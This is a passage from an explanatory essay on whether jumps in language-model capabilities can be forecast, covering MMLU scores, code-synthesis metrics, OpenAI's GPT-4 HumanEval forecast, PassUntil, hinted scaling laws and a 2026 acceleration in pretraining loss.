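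Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the letter-matching ability appeared only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, rather than because the task is inherently hard. If so, extra practice should help small models. There was already a sign of this before Gopher. UnifiedQA, an 11B-parameter model with additional training on question answering, scored 48.9% on MMLU, higher than the 175B-parameter GPT-3. That result was a reason to doubt that only very large models could do well on the test.

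Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined the effect of such practice across many models. They define "training on the test task" as using knowledge of a benchmark when training a model, for instance by including exam-style questions. They distinguish this from cheating, which is training on the test questions themselves. To make the comparison fair, they gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks before testing it.

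Without this adjustment, newer models did better on MMLU than older ones trained with the same computing power, and high scores seemed to emerge only at large scale. The adjustment put old and new models on the same scaling law, with accuracy starting to rise at a much smaller scale. Apparent jumps largely vanished, including some that the choice of scoring rule could not explain. This is compatible with the threshold that Du and colleagues found, since partial credit for the right letter does not help a model that cannot match answers to letters, but practice might help it.

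The adjusted scores measure what a model can do after practice, unlike the original scores, which measure what it does when someone first types in an exam question. The adjusted score is often more useful to a developer worried about hidden abilities. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) tried to use the same idea to make forecasts, with MMLU among its tasks.

Training the same model on the same data may not always produce the same MMLU score. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers replaced the last layer of small Qwen2.5 models with random values, then trained them again on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, using many different random starting points. When the mixture contained enough MMLU questions, the 0.5B model's scores fell into two clusters, as if some runs had relearned the task and others had not. Larger models relearned it reliably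 from the same mixture. The experiment tested relearning rather than learning for the first time, but it is a reason for caution about the Gopher data, which include only one training run at each size.

Format also affects when knowledge shows up in tests during training. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested one model's knowledge of facts in several formats as it trained. The model could complete sentences stating the facts after 70,000 training steps and answer open questions about them after 85,000. Multiple choice took 99,000 steps, and questions that reversed the usual multiple-choice task took 868,000. A test using only the reversed questions would have missed knowledge that the model had been able to express for most of its training.

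### The forecasts that existed

Unlike three-digit addition, MMLU had public forecasts before the jump appeared. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the benchmark's creators, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each forecasting question. Entrants predicted the best MMLU score that any system would reach by the end of June in each of the next four years. By September, the average forecast from 73 people was 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023.

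Gopher's score of 60.0%, published in December 2021, passed the forecast for June 2022 about six months early. Chinchilla passed the forecast for June 2023 in March 2022, about fifteen months early. The forecasters had also given ranges, and Steinhardt found that the actual score for June 2022 was far out in the tail of their predictions. This may be partly because Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a looser limit would have brought the result inside the range.

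Hypermind's forecasters also did badly in the next round. In July 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, but GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Other forecasters did well on the same question. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) places the result at the 66th percentile of the author's own forecast and reports that the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better. Steinhardt had warned at the time that combining two published advances would already give about 74%. One group's surprise is therefore weak evidence that nobody could have predicted a result.

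The forecasts also concerned the best score in the field, not the ability of any one model. To predict that score, forecasters have to guess what every laboratory will build, which methods it will use and when it will publish. They can fail just by not knowing that a strong model already exists. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, one participant reported staying out of the MMLU question in another tournament after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did. Forecasters can also get the best score right while misjudging every individual model, because a disappointing result at one laboratory doesn't matter if another does better.

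A developer about to train a 280B model knows its planned size and training data and can estimate its loss. The developer wants to know what this particular model will do, including in individual subjects, which forecasters in the Hypermind contest were not asked to predict. Even a perfect forecast of 60% would not have shown that Gopher would score 83% in marketing and 25% in abstract algebra.

Later forecasts of the field's best scores were often closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts with results on five benchmarks. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Three other forecasts were right or fairly close. Forecasters expected 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but the best system reached 82%.

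## Google's code-writing models and forecasts made before training

"Predictability and Surprise" takes its third example of a jump from Google models that write short programs. Google's researchers had measured success in two ways, and only one of the two curves looks like a jump. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's coding ability before it had finished training the model, so coding offers a direct test of whether developers can predict such improvements.

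### Two measures of the same programs

In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) tested general-purpose language models with 244M to 137B parameters. The training text came from web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. It included sites that discuss code, but these made up less than 1% of the tokens.

The test had 500 short Python problems, such as removing all the spaces from a string. Crowd workers wrote the problems, with three tests for each. The prompt gave a model a few solved examples, then the new problem and its tests. Each model made 80 attempts at every problem, or 40,000 programs in all, and the researchers ran each program to see whether it passed all three tests. They reported two results for each model:

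- Problems solved: the share of the 500 problems that at least one of the 80 attempts solved.
- Correct attempts: the share of all 40,000 programs that solved their problem.

Ganguli and colleagues plotted only the share of attempts that were correct, which rose from 6% to 13% when the model size doubled from 68B to about 138B parameters, after "very small increases over the previous two orders of magnitude". The share of problems solved rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of model size, reaching about 60% in the largest model. Austin and colleagues called this measure "quite predictable" and the share of correct attempts "less so".

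The measures differ because they are sensitive to different ranges of the model's success rate. If a model solves a problem in a fraction q of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 80 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^80.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 80 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |

When a model's success rate on a problem rises from 0.1% to 1%, the problem will probably go from unsolved to solved, but the share of correct attempts barely changes. A rise from 5% to 50% greatly increases the share of correct attempts, but the problem was probably already solved at 5%.

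Success was also very uneven across problems. The largest model solved about 60% of the 500 problems at least once, many of them on only one or two of 80 attempts. If it had succeeded on 13% of attempts at every problem, it would have solved practically all of them.

Austin and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on 100 of the problems, which helps show what changed between the 68B and 137B models. The last column below gives the number of correct attempts per problem solved.

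| Parameters | Problems solved | Correct attempts | Average success rate on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 35% | 4.5% | 13% |
| 68B | 48% | 8.0% | 17% |
| 137B | 63% | 20.8% | 33% |

In the last doubling of model size, the number of solved problems grew by about a third, while the average success rate on them doubled. Most of the jump therefore came from greater reliability on the kind of problem the 68B model could already sometimes solve. The share of problems solved also rose faster than a straight-line trend, by 15 points in this doubling after 13 points in the previous three combined. That may be chance, since there were only 100 problems, but it is a reason not to treat this measure as perfectly smooth.

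The share of problems solved is the better guide when a computer can test the answers and discard the failures. It also picks up weak abilities early, which matters if the worry is what a determined person could get out of a model. The share of correct attempts is more useful to someone who will take the first answer. Neither measure suggests that the ability was absent until the largest model. A 6% success rate is well above chance, because random text would almost never pass, and small models could already write grammatically valid Python about 80% of the time.

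Some programs passed the tests without solving the problem. When Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 problems, the number solved fell from 33 to 29. They also found that a program's textual similarity to a reference solution poorly predicted whether it worked. Partial credit for nearly matching text, which smoothed the curves for arithmetic, would therefore be of little use here.

The prompt affected scores almost as much as the last doubling in model size. The 137B model got 10.2% of attempts right when the prompt gave the new function's name but none of its tests, and 16.8% when it included all three tests. That difference of about 6.5 points is close to the 7-point jump that Ganguli and colleagues describe. The choice of solved examples in the prompt also mattered. With one set, the model solved 60% of the problems, but with many others it did far worse. Counting a problem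 as solved if any of the prompts worked raised the total to 66.4%. A curve of performance against model size that is based on one prompt therefore partly reflects how well that prompt suited each model.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

About a year after "Predictability and Surprise", OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described two forecasts that OpenAI had made from much smaller models. The first was a prediction of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. Shortly after training began, the researchers fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computing power, and the loss it predicted was very close to the actual one.

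The other forecast was of success on HumanEval, a benchmark of Python problems that, like Google's, involves running the model's programs. This time the smaller models had used at most 1/1,000 of the computing power. OpenAI assumed that

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, C is the computing power used in training, and the fit supplies the positive constants α and k. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. They registered a forecast for each group before training finished. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

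OpenAI's forecasts are strong evidence against the claim that specific abilities "can't be predicted ahead of time". OpenAI made them before it knew the results, and across a thousandfold gap in computing power, which is far larger than the gap between the Google models on either side of the jump.

But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, where a sudden gain would be most surprising, because it could not measure the small models' success rates on them. OpenAI also forecast an average logarithm, which, as with GPT-3's addition, does not determine the average success rate. A good forecast of the average logarithm is therefore not a forecast of GPT-4's headline score of 67%.

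OpenAI also wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". Its example was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet on its merits rather than its outcome. Scores had fallen as models grew, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further fall, but GPT-4 scored higher.

### Measuring very small success rates

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to recover the information that a score of zero hides. Their method, PassUntil, works as follows:

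1. Have a small model answer a problem again and again, checking each answer, until it has got one or two right. Give up after some large number of attempts, such as 100,000.
2. Divide the number of right answers by the number of attempts to estimate the success rate. Do this for every problem and every small model.
3. Fit the formula P(N) = exp(−c × N^(−α)), where P is the success rate and N the number of parameters. On a chart of log(−log P) against log N, this is a straight line.
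4. Extend the line to the size of the planned model and convert the result back into a success rate.

The formula comes from the same reasoning that Schaeffer and colleagues used for arithmetic.

Suppose a model with 100M parameters succeeds in 0.01% of attempts and one with 400M succeeds in 0.1%. The negative natural logarithm of the success rate falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If each further fourfold increase in size also cuts this figure by a quarter, the success rate will be 0.6% at 1.6B parameters, 2% at 6.4B and 11% at about 100B. On a test of 100 problems with one attempt at each, the two small models would probably both score zero, so the later rise would look sudden.

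Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30M to 2.4B parameters. They predicted the 2.4B model's HumanEval score from the smaller ones and reported a deviation of 0.05%. That is very small, but the series included a 1.5B model, so they did not have to extrapolate far. OpenAI's forecast extrapolated much further.

The method has other limits. When sampling stops at the first success, the estimate tends to be too high. A true rate of 1%, for example, gives an average estimate of nearly 5%. Sampling also takes a lot of compute when success is rare. The method doesn't work where a model can succeed by guessing, which rules out multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. On several tasks, success rose faster than the formula allows, so a straight-line forecast would have been too low. Hu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence" and suspect that several mechanisms inside the model contribute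 to the same task. Their models still improved smoothly on those tasks, but the improvement didn't fit the usual formula.

### How well forecasting works in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts are now often good when the smaller models already have some success. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17B parameters for *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They adjusted multiple-choice scores for guessing, then assumed that the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of training compute. They fitted this law to the smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

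The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, with 1.7 on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Krajewski and colleagues also found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better than predicting the loss first and converting that to accuracy, because the two-step method compounds errors. However, they fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so their result shows that a developer can predict how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not that a developer can predict its appearance.

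The harder case is the subject of van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. The researchers made a benchmark easier by giving models help, so that even weak models got some answers right. One kind of help was to show part of a worked solution. Another was to let a stronger model, which had the solution in front of it, influence each token that the weaker model wrote. In its simplest form, the law they fitted is

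accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₁C + b₂H + b₃))),

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are fitted constants. More help has the same effect as more compute, at a fixed rate of exchange. The researchers fitted the law to small models at many levels of help, then set H to zero to predict how a large model would do alone.

They tested this on Delphi, a family of models with 447M to 25B parameters. On GSM8K, every Delphi model below 10^22 operations of training compute scored between 0.5% and 2% without help, while the largest, at 10^23 operations, scored 25.9%. On an ordinary chart this looks like a jump. The hinted law, fitted only to models with at most 10^20 operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. A standard law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

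Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The standard method was sometimes far off. From two small Qwen2.5 models, it predicted a score close to 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

This is the most direct evidence so far that models with flat scores can still provide enough information to forecast a jump. But the large models already existed, and van Adrichem and colleagues chose the form of their law after examining the whole range of sizes. The method needs a worked solution to every problem, which may be hard to supply for abilities that no model or person has yet shown. It also needs repeated training runs. When most sizes had only one run, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

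Another approach is to keep updating the forecast during training. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models solutions written by experts and measured how closely the models' predictions followed them, especially on informative tokens. From early copies of a model, they forecast its accuracy after up to 18 times as much training compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods. A developer using this approach would get a warning partway through a training run, but not before deciding to start it.

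These successes are compatible with the earlier finding by Lourie and colleagues that most tasks did not improve predictably as the loss fell. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the training of every model and left out scores near chance, while Lourie and colleagues looked across many tasks and setups. A developer with a consistent family of models and a suitable test can expect errors of a few points. Someone who extends a line through a few published scores on a benchmark of their choice should expect to be wrong much more often.

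Poorly tuned small models cause some of these failures. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4M to 34M parameters. The researchers got an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but saw no law when they tried only 4 or 16. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so comparing poorly tuned models can hide a regular trend or create a false break.

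To forecast a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a developer has to predict how probability will shift among particular wrong answers as well as towards the right one. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% answers correctly if the three wrong options get 20% each, but fails if one of them gets 45%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which Schaeffer wrote with other colleagues, ends by calling for tests designed so that their scores scale predictably. Forecasting therefore depends partly on what developers choose to measure, and they can only design such tests for abilities they have thought of.

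### A change in the loss trend

Recent data also complicate the claim in "Predictability and Surprise" that loss falls smoothly with scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which is the loss after a model has learned from text but before further training on tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

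The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to loss against release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

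This does not refute scaling laws, which predict loss from scale rather than the date. But if computing power had grown at a steady rate and nothing else had changed, a power law would have predicted a gradual slowdown. The acceleration must therefore come from faster growth in scale, better methods or a problem with the measurements. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of delayed research at once. That would explain the timing without any change in the pace of discovery. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the bend is an artefact of measurement, but considers this unlikely.

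OpenAI's 2023 forecast of GPT-4's loss succeeded because the small models used the same training methods as the large one. A scaling law fitted to one set of methods can't predict when researchers will find better ones. A developer who has settled on how to train its next model may therefore be able to predict that model's loss very accurately, but not the trend over several years.

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave much unknown about a model's abilities. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast is a partial exception, although it was based on computing power rather than loss.

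Training after pretraining weakens the link further. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving rewards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.
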